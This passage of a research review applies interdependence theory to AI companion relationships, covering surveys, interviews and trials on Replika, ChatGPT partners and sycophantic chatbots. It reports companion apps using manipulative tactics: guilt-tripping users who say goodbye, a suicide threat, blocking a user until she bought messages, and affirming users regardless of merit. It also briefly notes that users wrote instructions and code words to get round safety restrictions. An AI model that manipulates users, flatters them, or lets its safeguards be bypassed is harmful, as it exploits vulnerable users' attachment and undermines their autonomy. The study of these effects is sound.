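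But many of them blamed the developers and saw the chatbot as a fellow victim. One woman told the researchers that the ban had hurt her Replika, which often complained about it. People who aren't angry with their partner have no urge to retaliate, so they don't need to restrain themselves. These users were angry with Luka, and they used both active responses against the company. Some demanded that it reverse the change (voice), and others looked for a different product (exit).

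People in human couples also find it easier to forgive a sharp remark if they can blame it on a bad day at work, but they can't be sure their partner didn't mean it. Replika's users didn't have this doubt because the company had changed the software, so forgiving the chatbot was easier than forgiving a person usually is.

Willingness to sacrifice describes their behaviour better. They had lost something they wanted, and some stayed because they believed it would benefit the chatbot. One remembered how Replika had helped and felt it was now "the time where I needed to be here for her". This looks like a transformation of motivation, although there was no one to benefit from it.

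Staying may also have changed how users saw themselves. Van Lange and colleagues suggested that people infer their commitment partly from what they have given up, and the participant who role-played a wedding during the ban said that this was when the strength of the feelings became clear. A sacrifice may therefore deepen the commitment of the person who makes it even without a real partner. Mutual cyclical growth also requires a real partner who comes to trust that person more.

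### The work of keeping a ChatGPT partner

People with partners on general-purpose chatbots have been through similar disruptions. Lee, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT*, interviewed 13 people with AI companions, surveyed 43 and analysed 41,867 posts and comments from a Reddit forum for people with AI partners. The interviewees' relationships had lasted ten months on average. None had intended to start a romance with an AI, and many had begun by asking for help with tasks such as job applications or fiction. Eleven of the 13 were women, so strong attachment to a chatbot is not limited to the mostly male users in the Replika study.

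In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model behind many of these companions, with GPT-5, with little warning to users. Many felt that the company had silenced or "lobotomized" their partners. A third of the discussion on the forum was about model changes or ways to cope with them. The mood of the posts had been slowly improving before the release and slowly worsened afterwards, though the shift was slight. Some people preferred the new model, including one who was glad that the companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic".

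Users worked hard to undo the damage. They kept records of the relationship's milestones and the companion's personality, often in separate documents, and regularly shortened them to fit the chatbot's limited memory. They repeated particular phrases that seemed to bring the old character back. Some wrote standing instructions to stop the safety restrictions from interrupting, or used code words such as "glow" for "love". Others moved the companion to another company's model by copying over its records and instructions.

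All this work is an investment, but users don't have to lose it when they change products, because they can take a file of memories with them. Someone can leave OpenAI without, in their own eyes, leaving their partner, so the company has less power than it would if the companion existed only there. Still, one man who moved his companion to Gemini said he had to accept that the companion "would be a little bit different".

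The work also shows that an AI partner can take a lot of effort to keep. It has no needs of its own, but the user has to remember things for both of them and may have to start again after the next update. Some interviewees also let the companion's apparent wishes limit what they would do. They negotiated with it and praised it instead of just giving it instructions, and one refused to use tricks to get around its restrictions because that would be like trying to hack it. The software didn't require this restraint, but these users accommodated the chatbot because they had come to see it as a partner whose wishes counted.

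Lee and colleagues found that disruptions rarely ended relationships. But like Djufril's team, they recruited through communities for people with AI companions, where people who had given up on theirs would be scarce.

### Dependence, vulnerability and well-being

Depending on a chatbot may be good for some people and bad for others. *Feeling Vulnerable With My AI Companion* (Abboud, Pitardi and Marriott, 2026) applied interdependence theory to this question, using 1,131 online posts and a survey of 610 people. A companion's warmth and availability were associated with what the researchers call "positive" dependence, in which people felt less vulnerable and had greater well-being. The companion's emotional abilities and the company's control over it were associated with a feeling that the relationship was unequal. People who felt this were more vulnerable and had lower well-being.

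These results support the theory's neutral use of "dependence". Two people may need their companions equally, even though one feels secure and the other worries about the next update. They would score the same on a questionnaire that measured only attachment. The finding about emotional abilities is more surprising, since understanding replies are part of what attracts people to these products. Perhaps when a chatbot reads people's feelings well, they are reminded that they can't read it in return. The survey can't establish the direction of causation, because people who already feel vulnerable may be quicker to notice that a company controls their companion.

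### A four-week trial of warmer and colder chatbots

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) assigned chatbots to people at random, because interviews and surveys of existing users can't separate a chatbot's effects on people from what led them to it. They adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to produce five versions that ranged from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, talked about feelings and experiences they supposedly had, and expressed interest in building a relationship. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned each person to discuss either personal matters or British politics.

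| Outcome | Warm versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, first session | 11 points higher out of 100 |
| How engaging it was, twentieth session | 4 points higher |
| Feeling understood by it | 10.3 points higher |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 points higher |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | 5.8 points higher |
| Emotional health after four weeks | No difference (0.00 standard deviations) |
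| Social health after four weeks | No significant difference (0.04 standard deviations) |

As the weeks went by, people enjoyed the warm chatbots less and felt less understood by them, but they became sadder about conversations ending, particularly in the last week, when they were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation between wanting and liking. In interdependence theory, people can similarly need a relationship that no longer satisfies them. However, the trial didn't measure investments or alternatives, so it doesn't show that people depended on the chatbots in the theory's sense.

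The lack of benefit doesn't rule out dependence either, because outcomes in the theory are what people believe they get from a relationship, and they can be wrong about what is good for them. The result for emotional health is also fairly precise, since the data are compatible with a difference of at most about 0.05 standard deviations in either direction, which would be tiny. People who discussed personal matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. A comparison with a separate group who had only one conversation suggests that personal conversations did no harm but didn't bring the small benefit that political ones did. This comparison is weaker because people were not randomly assigned to that group.

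Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern they call a signal of dependency. One more person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one. Together with the reported odds, this implies rates of roughly 25% with warm versions and 21% with cold ones, so most of the people who showed the pattern would probably have shown it with a cold chatbot too. The method also sorted everyone into one of four groups by whether their ratings rose or fell, so even people whose ratings changed very little could be classified as showing the pattern.

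People became most attached to the moderately warm version rather than the warmest, perhaps because strong displays of emotion from a machine put people off. Participants noticed whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, but this made little difference to most outcomes. That fits poorly with the idea that shared history binds people to a companion, though four weeks of short conversations may not create much history to lose.

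A smaller study, *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra and Hernandez, 2025), followed 149 people for five weeks and encouraged 89 of them to use a commercial chatbot for social and emotional conversations. Attachment to AI in that group rose by 33 percentage points. This is a larger figure than Kirk and colleagues found, but the two aren't comparable, because Kirk and colleagues measured the effect of a warm chatbot against a cold one, and people can become attached to both. Their trial shows how attachment can begin in people who weren't looking for a companion, but it doesn't show whether someone who has been with a Replika for three years is better off for it.

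### Companions that make demands

The evidence so far fits a partner that gives attention freely, with any burden on the user coming from the company or from the user's own sense of duty. Some companions put more direct pressure on users, especially when users try to leave.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges and then said goodbye, 1,200 times in all. In 43% of cases, the app used one of six manipulative tactics, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something they would miss. One example was "I exist solely for you. Please don't leave."

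How often users see such messages depends on how often they say goodbye. In three sets of real chatbot conversations, between 12% and 23% of conversations contained a farewell. If the 43% rate applied to all of these, users would get a manipulative reply in about 5% to 10% of conversations. Heavy users would get them more often, because more than half of the longest conversations contained a farewell.

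In experiments with 3,300 American adults, these tactics increased activity after a goodbye, such as the number of messages people sent, by up to 14 times. Most people write very little after a goodbye, so a 14-fold increase may mean only a few more messages. People stayed out of curiosity or anger, and enjoyment did not explain the effect. The tactics also made people more likely to say they would stop using the app, particularly when the language was needy or coercive. A company that wants to keep its subscribers therefore has some reason to avoid these tactics.

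Longer relationships can involve heavier demands. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. One woman's companion asked her every morning whether she really loved him and didn't believe her when she said yes. When a man mentioned that he was tired of studying, his companion said it was afraid he would stop talking to it once his life improved, so he asked what was worrying it. Another woman's AI boyfriend would block her during arguments until she won him back, which used up her free messages, so she had to pay for more. When a fourth participant tried to end the relationship, her companion threatened suicide.

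These users did hold back, reassure and make up, so AI companions do sometimes require accommodation. We can't tell how often from sixteen people, some of whom had posted publicly about their experiences. Chen and Hiniker suggest that companies intended it, but the users' chats can't show that. Another user had created the companion that threatened suicide, basing it on a mentally ill character in a book. Companions also varied, and one told its user that it might be good for her to go out and talk to people.

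Several people in the study by Lee and colleagues welcomed some friction, saying that being "called out" by their companion was a milestone in the relationship and that disagreement made it seem more real. But companions that voiced fears of disappearing also drew users closer, and probably encouraged users to do the work of moving them elsewhere. Users may find it hard to distinguish a chatbot that disagrees with them for good reason from one whose apparent distress keeps them talking.

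The premise that AI companions are undemanding therefore holds for many everyday conversations, but not for every product or long relationship. Even companions that seem demanding display more needs than they have. A chatbot that begs for reassurance is no worse off if the user closes the app, whereas a human partner may lie awake. The user can walk away from a quarrel with a chatbot without harming anyone else, even if it doesn't feel that way.

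This difference affects what someone might learn from accommodating an AI companion. A person who apologises to a hurt partner has to work out what went wrong and whether the apology helped. The woman whose AI boyfriend blocked her could learn which words ended the argument, but there was no injury to understand or repair. She may have been practising how to placate a jealous partner, a habit that could harm her in a human relationship. A study that treated all companion users as free from demands would group her with someone whose chatbot agrees with everything they write.

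## Young adults who have both a human partner and an AI companion

People who have both a human partner and an AI companion are a direct test of the alternatives prediction, which says that an attractive AI makes someone need their human partner less and so commit less. Research on AI companions has mostly measured attachment to the AI. The largest study of these people's relationships with their human partners comes from Brigham Young University in Utah.

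*Secret Soulmates* (Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married. Their average age was 25, and 59% were women. Fifteen percent said they often chatted with an AI companion that acted like a committed romantic partner, and another 34% had at least tried it. Married people were more likely to chat often than those who were dating (17% versus 13%).

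These rates may be too high for young Americans in general. The participants came from a survey company's online panels, and 15% described themselves as completely or mostly homosexual, well above the share in most national surveys. Willoughby and colleagues cite a Gallup survey in which 10% of people aged 18 to 28 had used a chatbot as a girlfriend or boyfriend in the past month. "Often" was the top of a four-point scale, and the researchers take it to mean at least once a month, so it could include both monthly and nightly chats.

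Among users, 68% agreed that AI companions enhanced their human relationships, and 54% said the companions had replaced specific human relationships. Among regular users, 30% said their partner knew nothing about their use of AI companions.

### More satisfied but less stable

The survey used five questions to measure satisfaction, three to measure the stability of the relationship and four to measure the quality of the couple's communication. The researchers compared the 9% of participants who often both chatted and role-played with an AI companion with everyone else. They adjusted for age, sex, sexual orientation, education and religious attendance.

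| Chance of a high rating | Frequent users | Everyone else | Difference in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 56.9% | 49.3% | 36% higher |
| Stability | 28.2% | 42.4% | 46% lower |
| Communication | 73.9% | 82.4% | 40% lower |

The report describes the 46% as a fall in the likelihood of a stable relationship, which makes the difference sound larger than it is. The 46% is a fall in the odds, which are the chance of having a highly stable relationship divided by the chance of not having one. The odds are 0.39 for frequent users (28.2 ÷ 71.8) and 0.74 for everyone else (42.4 ÷ 57.6). Frequent users' chance of having a highly stable relationship is 14 percentage points lower, or about a third. That is still a substantial gap, and it could be wider between frequent users and people who never use AI companions, because "everyone else" includes occasional users.

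When the researchers analysed the satisfaction questions separately, physical intimacy was the only part of the relationship that frequent users were more likely to be satisfied with. They also reported slightly more sex with their human partners. Willoughby and colleagues suggest that AI companions may produce a "fragile satisfaction", in which people feel better because they avoid difficult conversations with their partners. The lower communication scores fit this idea, but the survey didn't ask which conversations people had avoided.

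A master's thesis by one of the report's co-authors, *The Artificial Maintenance of Relationship Satisfaction* (Hakala, 2026), analysed data from the same 2,431 people using structural equation modelling, which estimates several associations at once. People who used romantic AI companions more had less stable relationships, and the strength of this association depended on how realistic they thought the companion was. Use had no significant association with satisfaction overall, but it did among people who found their companion highly realistic. The two analyses agree about stability, but the finding about satisfaction depends on the method of analysis. Their agreement isn't a replication, because they share the same participants.

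The alternatives prediction implies lower stability without lower satisfaction, because a better alternative reduces commitment but not satisfaction. Higher expectations would have reduced satisfaction.

Frequent users did compare their partners with the AI, however. In the report's main text, 60% wished their partner behaved more like their AI companion, and 68% wished conversations with their partner were more like those with the AI. (The report's summary gives 50% and 56% for the same statements, so the exact figures are uncertain.) These wishes fit the expectations prediction, but they weren't accompanied by lower satisfaction. People may be able to wish a partner were more patient without being disappointed in the partner they have.

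*The Function of Romantic Love* (2025) found that people with desirable alternatives to their partner were less satisfied, even if they were in love, and found the same in a study that followed people over time. If an AI companion worked just like a human rival, frequent users should have been less satisfied too. Perhaps they don't see it as a rival, or it also improves life with their partner enough to offset this. The survey can't settle the question because its results don't show whether AI companions made life without the partner look better, which the alternatives prediction depends on.

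### Why the survey can't show what causes what

According to a heading in the summary of *Secret Soulmates*, AI companions "decrease" relationship stability, but the text below the heading describes the direction of causation as unclear. Each participant answered once, so the survey can't show whether the AI companion or the unstable relationship came first.

Some people turn to an AI because their relationship is already in trouble. One student interviewed for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) started talking to her AI when her boyfriend was thinking of leaving her. This could even explain the combination of high satisfaction and low stability. Johnson and Rusbult found that how much people devalued alternatives was more closely linked to their commitment than to their satisfaction. Someone who is satisfied with a partner but not very committed would therefore have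 little reason to dismiss an appealing chatbot.

A third trait could also cause both relationship strain and AI companion use. *Romantic AI use is surprisingly common and linked to poorer mental health* (Dolan, 2025) describes an earlier American survey in which people who used these technologies more were more depressed and less satisfied with life. Depression can strain a relationship and make an undemanding companion attractive.

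An invented example shows how strong such a trait would have to be. Suppose AI companions have no effect on 2,000 people with partners, 600 of whom are depressed. Only 20% of the depressed people have highly stable relationships, compared with 50% of the others. But 25% of the depressed people use an AI companion often, compared with 5% of the others.

| | Depressed | Not depressed | Highly stable relationships |
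|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent users | 150 | 70 | 65 of 220 (29.5%) |
| Everyone else | 450 | 1,330 | 755 of 1,780 (42.4%) |

The gap is almost as large as the one in the survey, even though the chatbots have no effect in this example. But it is that large only if depressed people are five times as likely as others to use an AI companion. If they were only twice as likely (14% against 7%), the gap would shrink from 13 points to about five. Depression alone would then leave much of the survey's result unexplained, though several traits together might account for it. The researchers did not adjust for mental health.

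Following people over time would show whether relationship stability falls after someone starts using an AI companion, and questioning both partners would show whether that person's partner notices any change. No published study appears to have done both with couples in which a partner has an AI companion.

### Closeness to a chatbot and to a person

A chatbot can weaken commitment as an alternative to a partner only if it offers some of what a partner offers. Masterson, Ye and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared three groups of 50 Americans in *The Imitation of Intimacy* (2026). One group had an intimate relationship with a chatbot, another had a human partner nearby, and the third had a long-distance human partner.

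People felt less intimacy with chatbots than with human partners. On a seven-point scale that covered empathy and mutual disclosure, chatbot users averaged 5.70, compared with 6.18 for people with a partner nearby and 6.16 for those in long-distance relationships. Distance therefore made no difference to how close people felt to a human partner. Still, 5.70 is a high score, and chatbots appear to meet much of the need to feel understood for people who like talking to them.

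Masterson and colleagues also conclude that chatbots can be as satisfying as human partners, because they found no significant difference in satisfaction between the groups. But their analysis compared people who reported equal intimacy. Chatbot users had less intimacy, which was the strongest predictor of satisfaction, so they could still have been less satisfied overall. Fifty people per group is also too few to rule out a modest difference.

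The chatbot users had chosen their chatbots and kept using them, so the sample leaves out people who tried one and found it unfulfilling. The sample was also meant to include only relationships of seven to 18 months, but relationships with human partners averaged almost two years, so the screening evidently didn't work for everyone. The study also compared different people's relationships, and someone with both a spouse and a chatbot might rate the chatbot lower than a single person would, or value it for different things.

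In written answers, 27 of the 50 chatbot users said they wanted the relationship to become physical. These users wanted more than to be listened to, which supports rating alternatives separately for each need.

### What users say about their human relationships

Interviews can show how an AI companion might change someone's behaviour towards a partner, but not how often it does. For *The AI Amplifier Effect*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 people in a Chinese-language online community for AI romance, ten of whom also had a human partner. Chen and Hiniker asked 16 young adults, apparently the same people as in their study of breakups, how an AI romance had affected them.

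Some people became less willing to put up with others. One woman told Pang and colleagues that she had grown more selfish and got upset when friends disagreed with her, and that her partner, friends and therapist had all noticed. When friends disappointed her, she turned to the AI. She needed it to take her side and couldn't accept a neutral companion. She also lost patience with her dog after simulating it with a chatbot that left no mess to clean up, and said she would have given the dog away if her partner hadn't stopped her.

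The same woman still took mortgage problems to her partner, because a chatbot couldn't help with them. Another called her husband "the daily necessity" and the AI her soulmate. Both women depended on their partners for practical help, while the AI supplied much of the affection or support. Whether such a marriage can last depends partly on whether the spouse accepts the arrangement.

Conversation may be the first thing these young adults shift from their partner to their AI companion. A woman in the other study said she now took her worries to her AI companion first, and that this made her less interested in talking to her boyfriend. She called him "probably the biggest victim of that" but didn't consider it a big problem. This is a small example of the investment prediction, because her boyfriend no longer hears things she might once have told him.

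Expectations changed in more than one direction. One man compared people with Grok, his "perfect model", and quickly noticed their faults. Another realised he wanted a partner who was "a little more obedient". But a woman whose ex-boyfriend had never listened to her talked to a chatbot that did, and decided to look for a partner who would listen too. A fourth participant said she could accept an arranged marriage without love, because her AI companion had already given her an ideal relationship. The expectations prediction doesn't cover her case, in which an AI lowered what she would ask of a spouse.

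Having both kinds of relationship may keep expectations realistic. One woman said that people who keep seeing others while dating an AI get a clearer sense of what humans can and can't do. If she is right, AI companions should raise expectations most among people who have withdrawn from others, and partnered users would be a poor group for studying the effect.

#### Users who became better partners

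Others said their AI companion had helped them treat people better. One participant in the Chinese study found that her relationship with her human partner improved once the AI relieved some of her stress. In the American study, a man whose former girlfriend hadn't liked him talking to anyone else said his AI companion had encouraged him to have a life of his own. He thought this had made him "a better boyfriend for the future". A woman learned from a chatbot to tell a boyfriend straight away when he upset her, instead of saying nothing and exploding later. In Rusbult's scheme, she had replaced a destructive response with voice.

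The student who turned to an AI while her boyfriend was thinking of leaving described changes for both better and worse. She came from a family that lashed out when frustrated. She learned with her companion to pause and name what she felt, and she said she now stayed calmer when other people lashed out at her, which is close to a description of accommodation. But she also found it harder to comfort people, because she had got used to receiving reassurance without giving any. A study that measured only accommodation would record her improvement but not her greater difficulty in comforting others.

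Nobody interviewed the partners, so the only evidence for these improvements is the users' own judgement. A man may believe he has become a better boyfriend because his companion has praised him for months. Most participants in the Chinese study were women, and all were active in the AI-romance community. The researchers also belonged to that community, and they acknowledge that this may have made their interpretation more favourable, though it also helped people speak openly.

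#### Do AI companions amplify what people bring to them?

Pang and colleagues attribute the different outcomes to what they call the amplifier effect. They argue that an AI companion strengthens whatever tendencies a person already has because it adapts to its user and rarely pushes back. Someone trying to recover from a bad relationship gains confidence, and someone who avoids people withdraws further.

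This would explain why a survey might find little average change in satisfaction even if many people's relationships improved or worsened. But the researchers identified people's tendencies after hearing how things turned out, so almost any outcome would fit the explanation. One participant had originally modelled her AI companion on a violent ex-partner and described herself as very irritable at the time. She gradually turned the companion into a gentler character and learned to stay calm when she faced complaints at work. A companion that amplifies existing tendencies could just as easily have made her angrier. To test the idea, researchers would have to measure people's tendencies before they started using an AI companion and predict who would benefit.

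### Giving up pornography for three weeks

Pornography is an older example of something that provides part of what a partner does but requires nothing in return. In *A Love That Doesn't Last*, Lambert, Negash and colleagues (2012) studied whether it weakens commitment. In a survey of 367 young adults, those who used more pornography were less committed to their partners. Another study, of 67 people, found that heavier users flirted more with someone other than their partner in an online chat. In a third, with 240 people, heavier users were more likely to have been unfaithful, and lower commitment statistically accounted for the link. These are associations, so, as with the survey of AI companions, it is unclear which factor influences the other.

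The remaining evidence is useful here because it includes an experiment. In-Mind's *A primer on porn and relationships* reports that researchers randomly assigned 20 people to give up either pornography or their favourite food for three weeks. At the end, those who had given up pornography were more committed to their partners than those who had given up the food.

The study had only twenty people, ten in each group, so a difference would have to reach about 0.94 standard deviations to be statistically significant. That is a very large effect for three weeks of abstinence. A study this small reaches significance only when its estimate is large, so the estimate is likely to be too high even if the effect is real. According to a research review reproduced by Fight the New Drug, which campaigns against pornography, some participants didn't fully abstain, which would normally make an effect harder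 to find.

Interdependence theory suggests another explanation for the result. People who abstain from pornography may see it as a sacrifice for the relationship and infer that they must be committed, but few would see giving up chocolate that way. Commitment could therefore have risen because people felt they had done something for their partner, rather than because they had lost an alternative.

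The experiment on commitment appears to have no direct replication. The review found only three studies of abstinence from pornography. One of the other two used a similar three-week procedure, but it shared researchers with the commitment experiment and measured people's willingness to wait for larger rewards rather than commitment.

Experiments that show people sexual material have had conflicting results. In a 1989 study, men who saw nude centrefolds then rated their partners as less attractive and reported less love for them. Dolan (2017), in *Study*, reports that three much larger replications failed to find this effect. But Dolan (2025), in *Heterosexual men rate partners less favorably after pornography exposure*, describes an experiment in which men rated their partners less favourably after an explicit film than after non-sexual material. In-Mind calls the experiments mixed and concludes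 that studies that follow people over time tentatively support a small harmful effect on satisfaction. The failed replications weaken the case for the expectations prediction, since they suggest that a brief look at an idealised alternative needn't make a partner seem worse.

AI companions are most comparable to pornography when people use them for sex. But an AI companion can also ask about someone's day and remember the answer, so it could replace a partner as a confidant and weaken commitment in ways that pornography can't. Unlike pornography, it could also help a couple by, for example, calming someone down before a difficult conversation.

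In the Brigham Young survey, frequent users of AI companions also reported more pornography use than everyone else, scoring 2.94 compared with 2.17. The researchers did not adjust for this difference when they compared the stability of relationships. If pornography weakens commitment, it may explain some of the instability among people with AI companions.

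## A three-week experiment with chatbots that affirm the user

The centrefold experiments showed people an idealised alternative once, for a few minutes. The expectations prediction is about people who get used to better treatment, so testing it properly means giving people that treatment repeatedly and then asking about the others in their lives. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this. It reports five studies with 3,075 American adults, run between January and April 2026. In one of them, people discussed personal problems with a chatbot for three weeks.

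### Three chatbots from one model

Ibrahim and colleagues built three chatbots from the same version of GPT-4o, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. The chatbots had identical instructions on tone, formatting and conversational style, and differed only in how they responded to the user's views.

The sycophantic chatbot was told to agree with the user and support their views. The neutral one was harder to make, because language models tend to side with users even without being asked. The model first wrote a reply without any instruction about whether to agree, and a second pass then removed any validating language. The challenging chatbot had the same basic instructions as the neutral one, plus a hidden exchange in which a user appeared to ask for flaws and contradictions in their reasoning.

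Suppose a user plans to skip a friend's birthday party because the friend forgot the user's birthday. The sycophantic chatbot might call this a fair response. The neutral one might give reasons for and against going, and the challenging one might ask whether the friend forgot on purpose.

The neutral chatbot is the right comparison because it differs from the sycophantic one only in affirmation. If users of the sycophantic and challenging chatbots react differently, either the affirmation or the contradiction could be the cause. In the three-week trial, users of the sycophantic chatbot were more certain of their views than users of the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than users of the neutral one. So being challenged probably made people less certain, and affirmation had little effect.

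However, all three chatbots were patient and had no needs, so comparing them can show the effect of affirmation but not the effect of spending time with something that never needs the user's help. In the theory's terms, the experiment varied the rewards of talking to a chatbot but kept the demands equally low.

### The support people want and the support they get

To find out what support people want from other people and from AI chatbots, the researchers asked 228 participants to describe a personal situation they wanted advice on. Some then thought of a person they would normally talk to about it and rated how important it was to get four kinds of support from that person. The others rated how important it was to get the same kinds of support from an AI chatbot.

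In a separate study, 391 people discussed their situation with either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot, then rated the support they received. The table gives the differences from both studies in standard deviations.

| Kind of support | How much more people wanted it from a person than from an AI | How much more the sycophantic chatbot gave than the neutral one |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional (understanding and care) | 0.77 | 0.54 |
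| Esteem (validation and recognition of strengths) | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Certainty (confidence about what to do next) | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Informational (practical advice and new perspectives) | −0.04 | 0.07 |

Affirmation increased the kinds of support that people mainly want from friends and family, but the differences in informational support were not statistically significant. If people judge their alternatives separately for each need, a sycophantic chatbot competes with a partner or friend mainly in meeting the need to feel understood and valued.

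The result for esteem is not surprising, since the researchers had told the chatbot to validate people. Nobody in the second study talked to a human either, so the study shows that the sycophantic chatbot was more supportive than the neutral one but doesn't test whether it was as supportive as a friend.

### Expecting a friend to be hard work

Next, 592 people named someone they would normally ask for advice about their situation, discussed it with one of the two chatbots, and then imagined discussing it with that person. Users of the sycophantic chatbot expected to need 0.18 standard deviations more effort to make the person understand than users of the neutral one did. This difference is small. A randomly chosen user of the sycophantic chatbot would expect to need more effort than a randomly chosen user of the neutral one about 55% of the time.

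They were also more likely to feel that they had already talked about the situation enough (0.26 standard deviations). This fits the investment prediction, but the researchers didn't check whether people then talked to the friend. Some may have done so anyway, and others may have used the time to talk about something more cheerful.

Both effects were stronger when the confidant was a friend or relative rather than a romantic partner. One possible reason is that couples talk every day anyway, whereas people often phone a friend because they have a problem to discuss.

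Effort is a cost in interdependence theory, so someone who expects a conversation with a friend to be hard work expects a worse outcome from it. This can be true even if their idea of what a good friend should provide is unchanged, so the finding about effort does not necessarily mean that people hold others to a higher standard.

### Twelve conversations in three weeks

The three-week trial had 1,364 participants, recruited to match the American population in age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of the three chatbots or to a group with no chatbot. Chatbot users had four conversations a week, each on a topic they picked from a list of 16 that included relationships, careers and personal habits. Each conversation had at least seven turns, and the chatbot had no memory of earlier ones. About 84% of the chatbot users completed all 12 conversations, and dropout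 rates were similar for the three chatbots.

The researchers specified their main outcomes before the trial. The table compares the sycophantic group with the neutral group on these outcomes and two others, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Sycophantic group compared with neutral group | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for friends and family over the chatbot as a source of advice | 0.19 weaker | Yes |
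| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference (−0.08) | Yes |
| Intellectual humility, or accepting that one may be wrong | No significant difference (0.01) | Yes |
| Rating oneself above the average person | No significant difference (0.06) | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | 0.20 lower | No |
| Time spent with other people | No significant difference (−0.03) | No |

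Satisfaction with real-world social interactions averaged 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group. The gap is about the same as if one person in five had rated their satisfaction a point lower. Both groups were fairly satisfied, and the sycophantic group did not see less of other people.

This result is the best experimental evidence for the expectations prediction, but it needs replication. The researchers had planned to measure satisfaction, but only as an exploratory outcome. When a trial measures many outcomes, some differences will appear by chance, so a result on an exploratory outcome deserves less confidence than one on a main outcome. The difference in satisfaction did remain significant after a correction for comparing the sycophantic group with more than one other group.

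The trial also can't show whether the sycophantic chatbot made people less satisfied or the neutral one made them more satisfied. Someone who regularly hears several sides of a problem might get on better with other people. Comparing both groups with the one that had no chatbot would help, but that group completed only the first and last surveys, and the researchers tracked satisfaction in the weekly ones. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for two weeks. Their satisfaction with social interactions rose by 0.14 standard deviations relative to a control group, just short of statistical significance.

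#### What did not change

Feeling understood by friends and partners tends to benefit people in other ways too, such as making them readier to admit they may be wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues found no such benefit from feeling understood by the sycophantic chatbot. Its users were no more intellectually humble than those of the neutral chatbot, and felt no better understood by other people. They felt better after each conversation, but their general emotional well-being was no different.

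Three weeks of affirmation also did not make people less humble or more likely to consider themselves better than average. They tended to rate themselves more favourably against particular people in their lives, but the difference (0.11 standard deviations) was not statistically significant. By contrast, PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports a better-than-average effect in experiments on political issues such as gun control. The results may differ because agreement about politics flatters people in a way that agreement about a career decision doesn't.

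People felt increasingly understood by both the sycophantic and the neutral chatbot over the three weeks, and the increase was steeper for the sycophantic one. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people felt less understood by warm chatbots as the weeks went by. The two trials differed in many ways, but perhaps the effect of a chatbot's agreement fades more slowly than the effect of its warmth.

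#### Turning to the chatbot for advice

The only main outcome that changed was people's preferred source of advice. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as they were to ask friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale. Feeling understood by the chatbot statistically accounted for 59% of this difference, finding the conversations helpful for 48%, and feeling good after them for 34%. These shares add up to more than 100% because the three factors overlap. Becoming more certain did not help explain the difference.

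Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, found a related shift among 981 people who talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. Among those who discussed personal matters, the share who would choose an AI to talk to about personal issues rose from 32% to 43%, and the share who would choose a person fell from 83% to 72% (people could choose both). Among those who discussed impersonal matters, both shares changed by less than two percentage points.

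So confiding in a chatbot seems to change whom people want to confide in, but daily use alone does not. The change may be smaller among people in general, because those of the 2,539 enrolled participants who disliked the conversations were probably more likely to drop out or miss sessions.

Both results fit the first step of the alternatives prediction, in which the chatbot becomes a better alternative for one need, but they concern what people say they would do. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people spent as much time with others as before, so there is no sign that they had started to withdraw.

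### Why the sycophantic group was less satisfied

To look for an explanation, Ibrahim and colleagues compared how understood participants felt by the chatbot and by the people in their lives. Participants in the neutral group felt more understood by the people in their lives, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group, the gap was only 0.13 points.

The researchers then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through some intermediate change. The narrower gap between how understood people felt by the chatbot and by the people in their lives accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction, or about 0.08 of the 0.19 points. The other 0.11 points were no longer statistically significant, though they may not be zero. How understood the chatbot made people feel did not by itself explain their lower satisfaction.

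This is what one would expect if people judged their friends against the chatbot. If a chatbot seems to understand them almost as well as their friends do, they may wonder why their friends need so much explanation, whereas one that seems to understand them far less well doesn't make their friends look worse by comparison.

But the gap combines two ratings, and the rating of other people could produce the same result even if users never compare people with the chatbot. Suppose two users both rate the chatbot's understanding at 5. One rates their friends at 7 and the other at 5. The second user has a narrower gap and is probably less satisfied with their social life, but that could be because their friends don't understand them very well, regardless of the chatbot.

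A narrow gap would therefore go with low satisfaction even if nobody compared their friends with a chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot also narrowed the gap, by raising its own rating. Together, these facts would make the gap appear to explain part of the difference in satisfaction between the groups. The analysis would probably also find that the chatbot's rating alone explained nothing, as it did here. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned the chatbots at random, but they couldn't assign the gap, so the evidence that the gap explains the difference in satisfaction is much weaker than the evidence for the difference itself.

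### Did the comparison level rise?

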